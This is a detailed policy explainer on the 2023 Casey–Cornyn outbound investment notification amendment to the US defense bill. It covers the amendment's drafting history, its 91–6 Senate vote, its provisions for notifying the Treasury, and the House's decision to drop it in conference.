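# The Casey–Cornyn Outbound Investment Transparency Act amendment to the 2024 US defense bill

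## What was the amendment, and how did it reach the Senate floor?

The Outbound Investment Transparency Act would have required American investors to notify the US Treasury before putting money or know-how into artificial intelligence, advanced semiconductors and four other technologies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Senators Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, proposed it as an amendment to the annual defense policy bill, and the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add it on 25 July 2023. House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final bill that December.

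Outbound investment is money that Americans put into businesses abroad, along with the expertise that comes with it. In 2023 the US government had no general system for reviewing it, though it had long reviewed some inbound investment and controlled sensitive exports. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews a small share of inbound investment, mainly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign owner control of an American business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). The President can block a deal that threatens national security. The Commerce Department runs export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreign buyers.

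Much ordinary business fell outside both systems. An American venture fund could buy a stake in a Chinese AI start-up, take a seat on its board and help it hire managers and find customers, largely without restriction as long as no controlled technology changed hands. The closest thing to a limit was a set of orders by Presidents Trump and Biden. These barred investment in the publicly traded securities of certain named Chinese companies with military ties, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Congress Takes a Step Forward on Outbound Investment* (2023).

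Casey and Cornyn offered their measure as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets policy for the Defense Department. Congress nearly always passes the NDAA. In the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, counted the 2023 bill as the sixty-third since 1961. Most bills never get a floor vote of their own, so senators try to attach their measures to one that will. According to Senator Wicker's *Wicker, Reed Applaud Senate Passage of the National Defense Authorization Act* (2023), the Senate considered more than 900 amendments that July and adopted 121, including one that settled the water rights of an Indian community in Montana.

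### The earlier proposals

The idea was at least five years old by then. In 2017 and 2018 Congress was rewriting the rules on inbound investment and exports, and an early draft of the investment law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, would have had CFIUS review some outbound deals as well. The provision covered American "critical technology companies" that contributed intellectual property to foreign firms through arrangements such as joint ventures. A legal analysis on JD Supra called it one of the more controversial parts of the bill. Both chambers removed it, which left outbound deals to export controls, according to American Action Forum's *Congress Passes Ambitious CFIUS Reform*. The Congressional Research Service attributes the removal to business pressure and "other policy considerations".

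Casey returned to the subject in 2020 with a much larger bill. Its second version was S. 1854, the U.S. Senate's *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021* (2021), whose original cosponsors included Cornyn and another Republican, Thom Tillis of North Carolina. It would have set up a committee of twelve departments and offices under the US Trade Representative. A company planning a covered transaction would have had to notify the committee, which then had 60 days to review the deal and decide whether it was likely to pose an "unacceptable risk" to a national critical capability. If so, the committee could recommend action to the President, who had 15 days after the review to announce a decision. He could suspend or prohibit the transaction if he found credible evidence of the risk and judged that no other law gave him adequate power to address it. The committee could also open a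 review without notice from the company. Lawyers called the arrangement a "reverse CFIUS".

The bill's scope was at least as contentious as its power to block transactions. "National critical capabilities" included medicines, protective equipment, weapons components and articles essential to critical infrastructure, plus the supply chains and services behind them. Covered transactions included any move by an American business to shift the design, production or servicing of such things to a country of concern. The bill would therefore have applied to a manufacturer relocating a factory as well as an investor buying shares, as Casey intended. Much of his testimony in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining Outbound Investment* (2023), the record of a hearing on 29 September 2022, was about offshoring. He discussed the shortages of the pandemic and cited an estimate that the United States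 had lost 3.7 million jobs to China between 2001 and 2018.

Before that hearing, the proposal's sponsors had tried to add it to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, but Congress left it out, as the law firm Crowell & Moring recounts in *Mandatory Notifications (and Potential Prohibitions) on Outbound Investment in China Ahead?* (2023).

The hearing revealed obstacles to the proposal. Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chairman, complained that nobody knew how much American investment was helping adversaries close the technological gap. Pat Toomey, the committee's senior Republican, doubted that the gap in the law was as wide as the sponsors thought. He pointed out that the Commerce Department could already stop a transfer of technology or procedural know-how to China when it came as part of an investment. In his view, that left the concern of Jake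 Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, about investments that "circumvent the spirit of export controls". Toomey took this to mean passing on operational and managerial skill, and he thought a "spirit" was too hard to define to be regulated.

Toomey also distrusted the presidents who would hold the power. Trump had used a national security statute to put tariffs on allies, Biden had kept them, and Toomey feared that a loosely drawn outbound law could be used for protectionism in the same way. He proposed limiting even a notification rule to direct investments in Chinese entities working on technology that an American exporter would already need a license to send to China. At the Senate Banking Committee, he offered to work with the sponsors on putting these principles into the next NDAA. The 2023 amendment moved partway toward his position by giving up the power to block investments,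 but its sponsors did not tie it to export licenses.

In the meantime, Congress settled for more study. According to Crowell & Moring, a December 2022 spending law gave the Treasury and Commerce Departments $10 million each to consider an outbound investment program and required them to report on what the program would require. The reports came out in March 2023.

That summer Casey and Cornyn tried to attach the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act to the Senate's NDAA. According to American Action Forum's *Senate Defense Bill Amendments Would Increase Scrutiny of Capital Flows*, some senators objected to the act's scope, and the sponsors responded with several drafts, the last of which was the Outbound Investment Transparency Act. Akin Gump adds that the sponsors were also responding to concerns from industry. Neither account names the senators who objected.

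CSIS's *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that the Biden administration had also worked with the two sponsors to get them to scale back their earlier versions. The administration probably objected to the breadth of those versions. It did not oppose restrictions as such, because it was then preparing its own executive order, which was expected to ban some investments outright. But the order would cover fewer technologies than even the slimmed-down amendment did, and a bill that reached medical supplies and factory relocations went much further.

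The amendment kept only a duty to notify the Treasury of outbound investments in six technology sectors, with no review committee or presidential veto. It no longer covered the supply chains for medicine and protective equipment that had prompted the original bill in 2020.

### The vote of 25 July 2023

Cornyn submitted the amendment on 18 July, according to the tracking site Bill Sponsor's list of each step, *Senate Amendment 931 to Senate Amendment 935* (2023). The Congressional Record lists Casey as joining him, along with the Republicans Dan Sullivan, Kevin Cramer and Pete Ricketts and the Democrats Debbie Stabenow and John Fetterman. Two days later the Senate agreed that adoption would need 60 votes. An amendment ordinarily needs only a simple majority, but leaders often agree to require 60 votes for a contested one so that it can come to a vote without a filibuster. That week, Marco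 Rubio's amendment to keep federal employees' retirement savings out of certain Chinese investments failed despite a 55 to 42 majority because it also needed 60 votes.

On the morning of the vote, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, said he would support the amendment and urged others to do the same. He acknowledged "concerns on both sides of the aisle" about its text and that of a second amendment, on foreign purchases of farmland. He said that he and the sponsors were committed to working through them in conference, where the House and Senate negotiate a single text from their two versions of a bill (Congressional Record, 25 July 2023, pp. S3503–S3512). A senator with doubts could therefore vote yes and expect another round of drafting.

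Casey spoke first for the amendment and emphasized that it required only notification. Companies planning to invest in the listed sectors would have "to notify—notify—the Department of the Treasury" before completing a deal. A few minutes later he described the requirement as "notify only". He told senators that industry, the Banking Committee and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had all vetted the proposal. He cited large figures for American investment in Chinese technology and argued that the government needed to know how much critical technology was leaving with the money, and could then decide how to protect it.

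In his speech, Cornyn said American companies had helped build the Chinese economy to near-peer status and had helped finance a military that threatens the United States and its allies. But his request was modest: "We are not asking for any sort of limitation on investments in the PRC." He called what to do about the investments "a debate for another day" and said the facts had to come first.

Outside the chamber, the two men were more open about the next step. In Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Casey Outbound Investment Amendment Passes Senate* (2023), a joint press release from the same day, Cornyn said the information would help the country "confront threats from our adversaries", while Casey called the measure "a strong first step" and hoped it was "just the start". The amendment did not restrict any investments, but its sponsors plainly expected that the information the Treasury gathered might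 lead to restrictions.

No senator spoke against the amendment in the debate, but six voted against it in roll call vote 196: the Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Mike Braun of Indiana, Mike Lee of Utah, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, and the independent Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona. Three senators were absent.

Immediately after vote 196, the Senate took up the farmland amendment, which required the President to prohibit buyers from the same four countries from purchasing American farmland and agricultural businesses, unless he granted a waiver. Of the six, only Paul voted no. The other five also backed Rubio's amendment two days later, according to the Congressional Record for 27 July, so they are unlikely to have objected to tough measures on Chinese investment in general. Tillis's vote is the hardest to explain, because he had cosponsored the 2021 bill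 that would have let the President stop transactions altogether. He may have disliked the new text or changed his mind about the whole idea.

The 91 votes show that nearly the whole Senate was willing to have the Treasury collect information, on the understanding that the wording could still change. How many of the 91 would have accepted a ban is unclear, and Cornyn had told them they did not have to decide that question.

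### From the floor to conference

The Senate passed the defense bill, S. 2226, with the outbound provision included, on 27 July 2023 by 86 votes to 11 (vote 212). Casey missed the vote because his mother had gone into hospital that afternoon, but he left a statement in the Congressional Record that he supported the bill. Braun, Lee and Paul voted against it, while Blackburn, Sinema and Tillis voted for it.

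The proposal has several labels. Its number as a Senate amendment is SA 931. Technically, it amended another amendment, SA 935, the substitute text for the whole bill by Wicker and the Armed Services chairman, Jack Reed. Cornyn's text and the farmland amendment were both headed Section 1083 because the drafters of each meant to add it at the end of the same part of the bill. In the version that the Senate passed, the outbound measure is Section 1085. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the stand-alone bill of the same name, S. 2678, as included in the Senate's NDAA but excluded from the enacted one.

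Immediately after the vote on S. 2226, the Senate took up H.R. 2670, the House's defense bill, replaced its contents with the Senate text, and passed it so that the two chambers would be negotiating over a single bill. The version the House had passed earlier in July contained no requirement to notify anyone about investment abroad.

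## What would the amendment have required of American investors?

The amendment would have required American investors to notify the Treasury in writing, usually at least 14 days before a deal closed. The text takes up less than three pages of the Congressional Record (2023) for 18 July, and much of it defines who and what the requirement would cover. The amendment would have added Title VIII to the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on the defense industrial base that also contains CFIUS's powers.

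### Investors, countries and sectors

The duty would have applied to any "United States person", meaning any US citizen, national or permanent resident, and any company, partnership or other entity organized under American law. Ownership did not matter, so the Delaware subsidiary of a Japanese bank would have counted. Akin Gump pointed out that the definition, on its face, excluded offshore funds controlled by American managers and might also exclude American companies' subsidiaries in third countries. An American who invested in such a fund might still have had to file, because the amendment covered both direct and indirect purchases of shares, but the text does not make this clear.

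The amendment took its list of countries of concern from a U.S. Code provision on military purchasing, *Acquisition of sensitive materials from non-allied foreign nations* (2022). The provision generally bars the Defense Department from buying certain magnets and metals made in North Korea, China, Russia or Iran. Neither text mentions Hong Kong, but Akin Gump presumed that a listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange would count as a listing in a country of concern.

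The six sectors were advanced semiconductors and microelectronics; artificial intelligence; quantum information science and technology; hypersonics (flight at more than five times the speed of sound); satellite-based communications; and networked laser scanning systems with both civilian and military uses. The program did not cover other business. In *China*, a Senate speech that November, Cornyn (2023) said he "couldn't care less" how many businesses invested in Starbucks or Burger King in that country.

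The text defined none of the six areas. For artificial intelligence, it set no threshold of computing power and did not specify types of use, so a company making translation software could have counted as well as one making targeting systems. The Treasury was to specify the sectors within each area. CSIS thought the Treasury could define the sectors but apparently could not add new ones, or new countries. The reporting rules support that reading for countries, since they required the Treasury to recommend to Congress whether to add or remove any. But the definition of a country of concern was "subject to" the Treasury's regulations, which leaves some doubt about whether the Treasury could have added countries itself.

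A 2023 summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Congress Outlines Scope of Notification Process for Outbound Investment in Non-US Jurisdictions*, gives a different list that includes batteries. It also describes a power to refer deals to the attorney general, who would decide whether to prohibit them. The adopted text contains neither batteries nor this power, so the firm was probably working from an earlier draft.

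### Which foreign businesses counted

Most of the rules concerned dealings with a "covered foreign entity". The term covered any business that was incorporated or organized in one of the four countries of concern, had its principal place of business there, or had its shares traded mainly on an exchange there. A start-up registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Beijing would therefore have counted.

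The definition also covered a business in another country if companies of these kinds together held more than 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. For example, if two Chinese companies owned 30 and 25 percent of a chip designer in Singapore, the designer would be covered because their combined stake would be 55 percent. If each owned 25 percent, it would not be covered, because their combined stake would be exactly half. The rule counted only the holdings of companies and other entities, so a Singapore firm that a Chinese citizen owned personally would not have been covered unless the Treasury used its power to add further kinds of foreign entity by regulation.

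The only exemption was for businesses that could show that a majority of their equity ultimately belonged to US nationals or to nationals of other countries approved by the Treasury. The text named no approved countries and barred only the four countries of concern from approval.

### Which deals counted

The amendment called a deal that required notice a "covered activity" and listed five kinds:

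1. Acquiring shares in a covered foreign entity, or a contingent right to shares, or contributing capital to one, in order to make income or a gain. The text set no minimum stake, and Akin Gump read it as covering passive investors as well as active ones.
2. Holding the entity's debt on terms that gave the lender governance or management rights like a shareholder's. An ordinary loan would not have counted.
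3. Setting up a wholly owned subsidiary in a country of concern for production, design, testing, manufacturing, fabrication or development in a covered sector.
4. Setting up a joint venture in a country of concern, or with a covered foreign entity anywhere, for similar work or for research. This category also took in contracts to develop new technology together, including those in which the American side contributed intellectual property.
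5. Acquiring operational ties to a covered foreign entity. These included supply and support arrangements, a board seat or even an observer's place on the board, an executive role, influence over operating decisions, and new relationships to provide services such as finance, marketing, maintenance or assembly.

The fifth kind went well beyond investment in the usual sense. Read literally, it would have required an American company to give notice of its first contract to maintain machines in a Chinese chip factory.

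The sentence that introduces the list also has words missing. It refers to an activity by a United States person "in a related to a covered sector". The missing words were probably about where the activity had to take place or whom it had to involve. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Senate Passed Amendment to the 2024 NDAA to Increase Oversight* (2023), took the rule to apply when the activity occurred in a country of concern or involved a covered foreign entity, which fits the list that follows. Cornyn and Casey introduced the same text as a separate bill on 27 July without repairing the sentence, and the gap appears in the policy database AGORA's copy of that bill, *Outbound Investment Transparency Act* (2023).

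The Treasury could have exempted three kinds of transaction: those it considered too small to matter, those in categories it found to be in the national interest, and "any ordinary or administrative business transaction". Each exception depended on regulations that the Treasury had yet to write, and the text gave no dollar figure for the first. The third mattered most, because supply contracts and marketing agreements are ordinary business for most companies. Unless the Treasury defined it broadly enough to exempt much of the fifth category, investors would have had to file a very large number of notices.

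### Filing the notice

An American planning a covered activity would have had to send the Treasury a "complete written notification" at least 14 days before the expected completion date. For a "secured transaction", the deadline would have been 14 days after completion. CSIS noted that the requirement applied only to new activity, so investors would not have had to report existing holdings.

The text defined neither phrase. Clifford Chance pointed out the first omission and Morgan Lewis the second. In American commercial law, a secured transaction is usually one backed by collateral, such as a loan that lets the lender seize equipment if the borrower defaults. The law firm Mayer Brown seems to have read the term this way in *Outbound Transaction Notification Regime* (2023), which contrasted secured transactions with "unsecured" ones. On that reading, the later deadline would have helped few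 people, because the amendment covered debt only when it carried governance rights.

The Treasury would have had to check promptly that each notice was complete and, if it was not, explain to the sender what was missing. The text did not say whether the 14-day period would then restart. An investor who closed a deal on schedule after filing only an incomplete notice might have broken the rule, since it required a complete one.

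### What the Treasury could do with it

The amendment would also have required the Treasury to set up a process for finding unreported deals, where information was "reasonably available". Morgan Lewis compared this to how CFIUS looks for undisclosed foreign takeovers.

The amendment would not have let the government delay a deal, attach conditions to it or stop it. An official alarmed by a notice would have needed another legal power, such as export controls, and would have had about two weeks to use it before the deal closed.

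The amendment would have made the information in a notice confidential. The information would have been exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and no agency or member of Congress would have been allowed to publish it. The Treasury could still have given it to Congress. The President or the Treasury Secretary could have authorized sharing it with other American agencies and with allied and partner governments, to the extent national security required. Information could also have been disclosed in legal proceedings or with the parties' consent.

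Every year the Treasury would have sent Congress a report listing each notice, with basic facts about the parties and the deal. The report had to break the notices down by sector, activity and country, describe trends and national security risks, and recommend changes to the program. It also had to recommend ways to support the same industries at home, the only remnant of Casey's broader 2021 bill. The report had to be unclassified, apart from an optional annex, but the amendment also banned publishing what investors had filed, and it is unclear from the text how much of the list the public could have seen. The Treasury and Commerce Secretaries would also have had to testify each year on the security threats from American investment in the four countries.

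The State Department would have been responsible for persuading allies to adopt similar notification rules and arranging to exchange information with them. Without such rules abroad, the Treasury would have seen only the American part of a financing round that also had European or Japanese investors.

### Penalties and regulations

Section 805 would have made it unlawful to fail to submit a notice or other information that the Treasury required, or to misstate or leave out a material fact.

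The section's heading includes the word "penalties", but the text specifies no fine or prison term. Mayer Brown expected the regulations to deal with penalties, which may have been optimistic because the section does not expressly allow the Treasury to impose fines. It does allow the President to direct the attorney general to seek "appropriate relief" in federal court, most obviously an order to file the missing notice.

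The Treasury would also have settled most of the other open questions. It would have had to define "covered activity", "covered foreign entity" and "party" further, and give specific examples of the activities and subsectors that counted. In doing so, it would have had to take public comment, keep compliance simple and cheap, ensure that the benefits outweighed the costs, and choose the least burdensome effective option. Under a closing clause, nothing in the title was to be read to "restrain or deter" investment abroad that posed no risk to national security.

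These instructions all favor a narrow rule. The definitions are broad enough that the Treasury could have written a demanding program, but a company that objected could have quoted several phrases in the statute against it. Senators voting on 25 July could not have known how many deals the program would cover.

The amendment would have let an agency hire up to 25 people without following some of the usual civil service procedures. It would have authorized "such sums as may be necessary" to run the program, without specifying an amount.

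### Four cases

A venture fund organized in Delaware that agreed to buy 5 percent of an AI start-up in Shanghai would have had to notify the Treasury 14 days before closing. The fund would have been a United States person, the purchase an acquisition of equity, and the start-up a covered foreign entity unless it could show that Americans or approved foreigners owned most of it. The exception for minor transactions depended on their value, not on the percentage acquired. A 5 percent stake costs $1 million if the start-up is worth $20 million and $100 million if it is worth $2 billion, and only the smaller purchase would have had much chance of falling below a threshold. Receiving a seat on the board would have been a covered activity in its own right. On Akin Gump's reading, the same fund organized in the Cayman Islands would apparently have had no duty to file.

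An American chip company opening its own design center in China would also have had to file if it set up a new wholly owned subsidiary for the purpose. The exemption for American-owned businesses would not have helped, because the rule on new subsidiaries applied whether or not the subsidiary was a covered foreign entity. Once the subsidiary existed, however, the exemption might well have covered it, and the parent could then have put in more money without filing. Akin Gump concluded that American companies' existing Chinese subsidiaries would be exempt, so a company that already had one could perhaps have avoided filing by placing the design center inside it. The amendment listed "research" among the purposes of a joint venture but not of a wholly owned subsidiary, so a pure research laboratory set up as a wholly owned subsidiary might also have fallen outside the rule.

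The notification rules are harder to apply to purchases of listed shares in a Chinese chipmaker. CSIS read the text as covering portfolio investment, and the text makes no exception for publicly traded shares. Taken literally, it would have required an American buying a hundred shares to tell the Treasury two weeks ahead, and so would a mutual fund that traded them every day. The later deadline for secured transactions would suit stock market trades much better, but a share purchase is not a secured transaction in the usual sense. The Treasury would almost certainly have exempted small purchases, but it is much less clear whether it would have exempted a large pension fund's holdings.

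The last case is a company registered in China but majority-owned by Americans. It meets the definition of a covered foreign entity but is exempt if it can prove who its ultimate owners are. That would be easy for a company with three American founders, but could be difficult for the subsidiary of a large listed corporation, whose shareholders may include funds from many countries. The text does not specify what proof would be enough. Once exempt, the company could sell shares to other Americans without any of them filing, even if it worked on military uses of AI. The text also does not specify when to measure ownership. An American who bought 60 percent of a Chinese-owned company would make it American-owned, and could argue that no notice was required. The amendment's purpose suggests that the test should apply before the purchase, but the Treasury would have had to clarify this.

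### When the duty would have begun

If the amendment had become law with the rest of the NDAA on 22 December 2023, the Treasury would have had 360 days, until 16 December 2024, to finalize its regulations. The duty to notify began 90 days after the regulations took effect, so it would have started on 16 March 2025 if they had taken effect on the day they were due. That is close to the earliest realistic date, since the text set no deadline for the regulations to take effect and agencies often wait weeks or months after finalizing them. By 16 March, the Treasury program that President Biden created by executive order would already have been running for more than two months.

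The two secretaries would have had to give their first testimony by 22 December 2024, before any investor had to file a notice. The Treasury's first annual report would have been due by 11 December 2025, covering just under nine months of notices. Congress could therefore have waited almost two years for its first full account of the investments.

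## Why did the House keep it out of the final defense bill?

Republican committee chairmen in the House disagreed about how to restrict investment in China, and the Speaker put off the decision. The amendment was only in the Senate's bill, so House negotiators had to accept it for it to survive conference.

On 29 November 2023 Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, and the chairs of its six subcommittees wrote to the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees to oppose the amendment. In the letter, which the House Financial Services Committee (2023) released, they objected to "a new bureaucracy to regulate Americans' investments abroad" and asked the negotiators to consider sanctions on Chinese companies instead.

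The same day, the Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill by its chairman, Michael McCaul of Texas, that would have banned some investments outright. McCaul praised the Senate's amendment but told his committee that it "may not be allowed to pass" in the NDAA, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks Restricting Outbound U.S. Investment into Chinese Companies* (2023).

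Bloomberg's *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023) reported on 1 December that Mike Johnson, who had been Speaker for about five weeks, had decided to leave the amendment out. He told five Republicans to settle the matter in the first quarter of 2024: McHenry, McCaul, the majority leader Steve Scalise, Mike Gallagher, who chaired the select committee on China, and Andy Barr of Kentucky, one of the subcommittee chairs who had signed McHenry's letter. Cornyn said Johnson had also agreed to "consider" a floor vote on McCaul's bill.

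### How a chairman can block a provision

The Armed Services Committees lead the negotiations on the NDAA, but the bill always contains provisions that fall under other committees. By custom, negotiators consult the leaders of those committees before accepting such a provision, and one chairman's objection is often enough to keep it out. The amendment would have added a title to the Defense Production Act, which falls under McHenry's Financial Services Committee, so his objection carried particular weight.

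However, no House rule gives a chairman a veto, and Johnson could have told the negotiators to accept the amendment anyway. Burack and Beaver (2024) made this point in *Mistake* for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had lobbied for the amendment. They mostly blamed McHenry and accused him of helping Wall Street hide its investments, but offered no evidence that financial firms had influenced him.

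Barr described a broader decision, telling Bloomberg that he expected all financial services provisions to come out of the NDAA, including cryptocurrency bills that McHenry had been trying to add. The two accounts are compatible. Removing the whole group let Johnson avoid choosing between his chairmen, but it also kept out the cryptocurrency bills McHenry wanted.

The House never voted on the amendment by itself, so nobody knows whether a majority would have supported it. The final text of the bill appeared in early December without it. The Association of American Universities' *FY24 NDAA Research Security Provisions* (2023) lists the amendment, Section 1085, as "Not adopted."

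The negotiators also publish a joint explanatory statement that covers the provisions they dropped. For a Senate provision, they usually note that the House bill had nothing similar and end with "The Senate recedes", meaning the Senate gave way. Wifcon's *Low-methane intensity natural gas pilot program*, a page on a government contracting website, reproduces part of the statement and includes many examples. Sometimes the negotiators add a comment or order a study as a substitute. For example, they dropped a Senate plan to assess five important American technologies that lacked export controls, but told the State Department to do the assessment anyway. AAU lists no comment or substitute for Section 1085.

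### Three proposals

The Senate's amendment required only notice, whereas McCaul's bill, H.R. 6349, would also have banned some investments. He introduced the *Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act* (2023) on 9 November with Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on his committee. It covered the same four countries as the amendment and five sectors: semiconductors, artificial intelligence, quantum technology, hypersonics and high-performance computing. The President would have had a year to list the technologies and products in those sectors that might pose a "particularly acute threat" to national security in the hands of a country of concern. He would then have had to issue regulations banning American investment in them. A second list would have covered less dangerous technologies, for which investors needed only to give notice.

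The bill relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, and allowed civil penalties. It went to McCaul's committee, while the Senate text had gone to McHenry's.

McCaul and Meeks's bill copied much of the amendment's list of covered activities but changed the scope. It would have covered Americans who knowingly directed an investment by a foreign fund, which would have narrowed the gap for offshore funds that Akin Gump had found in the amendment. But it exempted publicly traded securities, mutual funds and transfers from an American parent company to its own subsidiary. For investments it did not ban, the bill required notice within 14 days after a deal closed, whereas the amendment generally required notice 14 days before.

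McHenry instead favored the Chinese Military and Surveillance Company Sanctions Act, H.R. 760, which his committee had also approved unanimously. It would have imposed blocking sanctions, which freeze a company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. The House Financial Services Committee described the targets as any defense-sector entity in China, including companies already on a Treasury list of Chinese military and surveillance businesses. Its examples were the telecommunications company Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision, the chipmaker SMIC and the AI company SenseTime. The bill would also have required the government to assess whether to sanction companies on several other lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

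The chairmen were therefore involved in two disputes. The first was over whether to collect information or stop transactions, and McHenry and McCaul both wanted to go further than the Senate. The second was over whether to write rules for whole sectors or act against named companies. McCaul and the Senate favored sector rules, while McHenry wanted to target named companies.

Some groups that wanted a sector-wide ban still accepted notification as a start. In American Compass' *Coalition Letter* to the leaders of both chambers, the conservative policy group, the Heritage Foundation and five other signatories called disclosure the "starting point" and said that restrictions in additional sectors would be better still. They also supported stronger sanctions, but not as a replacement for the amendment.

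Congress could have adopted both approaches, since a law banning investment in military AI start-ups would not have prevented the Treasury from sanctioning Huawei. The unanimous votes in the two committees suggest that many members would have accepted either approach, and perhaps both. But McHenry offered H.R. 760 as an alternative to the amendment, and he objected to sector rules in general.

### Did China need American money?

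McHenry and his colleagues called it "a misconception" that American investors were fueling China's growth. They pointed out that foreign direct investment in China had turned negative for the first time on record and that American venture capital there was at a ten-year low. They added that China was the world's largest exporter of capital, with foreign exchange reserves that might amount to $6 trillion.

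Casey had given the Senate a very different picture on 25 July. According to the Congressional Record, he cited testimony to the Intelligence Committee that American companies' capital investment in China in 2020 came to "over $200 billion just in artificial intelligence". He also gave figures of over $21 billion for semiconductors and over $50 billion for biotechnology.

Casey's AI figure cannot be one year of direct or venture investment. *Two-Way Street* (2021), a survey of US–China investment by the research firm Rhodium Group, put American direct investment in China at $8.7 billion across all industries in 2020. Casey's figure for AI alone is about 23 times as large. Rhodium counted venture capital separately and found that it also declined slightly that year. The firm's data, which McHenry's letter cited, put American venture capital investment in China at $14.4 billion in 2018, about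 a fourteenth of Casey's figure.

Casey did not name the witness, but his source was probably *Threats to U.S. National Security* (2022), Nazak Nikakhtar's written statement for a hearing on 11 May 2022. Nikakhtar was a trade lawyer who had run export controls at the Commerce Department as an acting under secretary. At the hearing, Cornyn quoted a $3.5 trillion figure from her testimony and described it as the market value of American financial holdings in China in 2020, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Countering the People's Republic of China's Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance* (2022).

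Market value includes shares that Americans bought years earlier and any rise in their price since. If the $200 billion came from the same set of figures, it was probably the value of American stakes in companies that worked on AI, including large listed ones. In that case, Casey was wrong to present it as investment made in 2020. Estimates of total holdings also differ widely. According to American Compass, Gallagher put American investment through China's public markets at more than $1 trillion, which is less than a third of the figure Cornyn quoted.

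McHenry's point about the sums was better supported, since national totals show that China as a whole had plenty of capital. But a young chip design company in Shenzhen might still have had trouble replacing an experienced Silicon Valley investor who would also find it customers and managers. McCaul objected to this combination of money and help, saying that Americans could use their "know-how, network, and money" to build up a Chinese company.

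The China analyst James Mulvenon told the Intelligence Committee that China's programs for recruiting foreign researchers gave it access to people who could explain what a stolen blueprint left out. That is some reason to take the know-how seriously, but he was talking about scientists, and a venture investor may know much less about how to make the product.

The confusion over the figures was an argument for notification. Two senior senators who had worked on the subject for years relied on totals that did not separate new investment from old, or passive holdings from those that came with a board seat. The amendment would have given Congress a much better breakdown of new deals, but investment had declined, so there was less to discover than Casey's speech implied.

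### Americans on Chinese boards

McHenry and his colleagues thought that American investors gave the United States influence over Chinese technology companies and information about them. They wrote that they wanted "Americans on the boards of Chinese companies" to spread Western standards. The House Financial Services Committee said that under Section 1085, "those board seats would go to Chinese citizens."

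The amendment required only notice, so it would not have taken a seat from anyone. The prediction would have come true only if the duty to notify discouraged Americans from investing at all, and the letter did not explain why it would.

The amendment could plausibly have deterred some investors. CSIS predicted a "chilling effect" because the amendment would show investors that Washington was willing to influence their ventures abroad. An investor might reasonably fear that Congress would soon ban the deals it required him to report, especially as Casey called the measure a first step. A Chinese founder with several offers might also prefer an investor who did not have to describe the deal to the US government. But nobody in the debate estimated how many investors would withdraw. A filing would have cost a large fund little compared with the deal itself, and the amendment provided for confidentiality.

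The deterrence argument also creates problems for both sides. Casey and Cornyn had told senators that they were asking only for information, but if notification drove investors away, it would partly restrict investment. McHenry was arguing that the amendment was too weak to hurt China but strong enough to make Americans lose their influence. Both claims could be true only if Chinese companies could easily replace the Americans who left, so his argument about board seats depended on his argument about capital.

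American Compass and its allies rejected the idea that American investors would change Chinese companies. They argued that the investors would instead be pressured to change, because businesses in China succeed only with the Communist Party's approval. They cited Hollywood studios and sports leagues that censored themselves to keep their access to the Chinese market. Those examples show that China can influence American companies that want Chinese customers. They are weaker evidence that it can influence venture investors, who may have no Chinese sales to protect but do need permission to take profits out of the country.

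Another difficulty with McHenry's preferred bill is that its blocking sanctions would have forced Americans off the boards of sanctioned companies. He could answer that he wanted to cut off only military companies and keep Americans involved in the rest, but that policy requires the government to identify the military companies in time.

He also claimed in his letter that nobody in the Chinese Communist Party was proposing rules to stop Chinese nationals from taking over American technology companies. The comparison was poor, since Beijing has long controlled both inbound and outbound investment, as CSIS noted.

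### Sanctions and export controls

McHenry thought sanctions were better because they cut off revenue and technology. Blocking sanctions would have stopped Americans from buying a company's products or selling it parts, whereas a notification rule alone would not have taken any money from Chinese companies. He and his colleagues cited correspondence from September 2023 in which the Treasury called the possible consequences of H.R. 760 for China "catastrophic", and they took this as proof that sanctions work.

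The Treasury's warning is good evidence that the bill would have done serious damage. That damage might have spread beyond the intended targets, because companies such as SMIC and Huawei had customers and suppliers in many countries. The letter quoted only one word from the Treasury, so we can't tell from it whether officials were also worried about American businesses. The letter also described Executive Order 14105 as a notification approach, although the order provided for bans as well.

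McCaul replied that companies on a list "simply change the names of their companies". This was somewhat exaggerated, since changing a name does not lift a sanction, and blocking sanctions automatically extend to businesses at least half owned by sanctioned companies. But owners can set up a new company with different shareholders on paper, and the government then has to find it.

Timing seems a more serious problem. The government can sanction a start-up only after learning what it does and who its customers are. By then, its first investors may already have given it the help it most needed. A sector rule applies from the first round of funding. American Compass made a similar point, calling sanctions "piecemeal and backwards-looking", and complained that the government was lax in enforcing even mandatory sanctions on China.

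A sector-based rule covers many companies that have nothing to do with the Chinese military. It also requires investors to work out whether a business belongs to the sector, and the amendment did not define "artificial intelligence". An investor can check a list of names in minutes, though the coalition claimed that broad prohibitions would be more predictable.

Finally, McHenry argued that the government already had the powers it needed. He wrote in his letter that if the aim was to stop the transfer of know-how, export controls already did so, and that anyone who saw a "gap" either misunderstood the law or thought the existing tools were too tough on China. Pat Toomey had made a milder version of this argument in the Senate in 2022.

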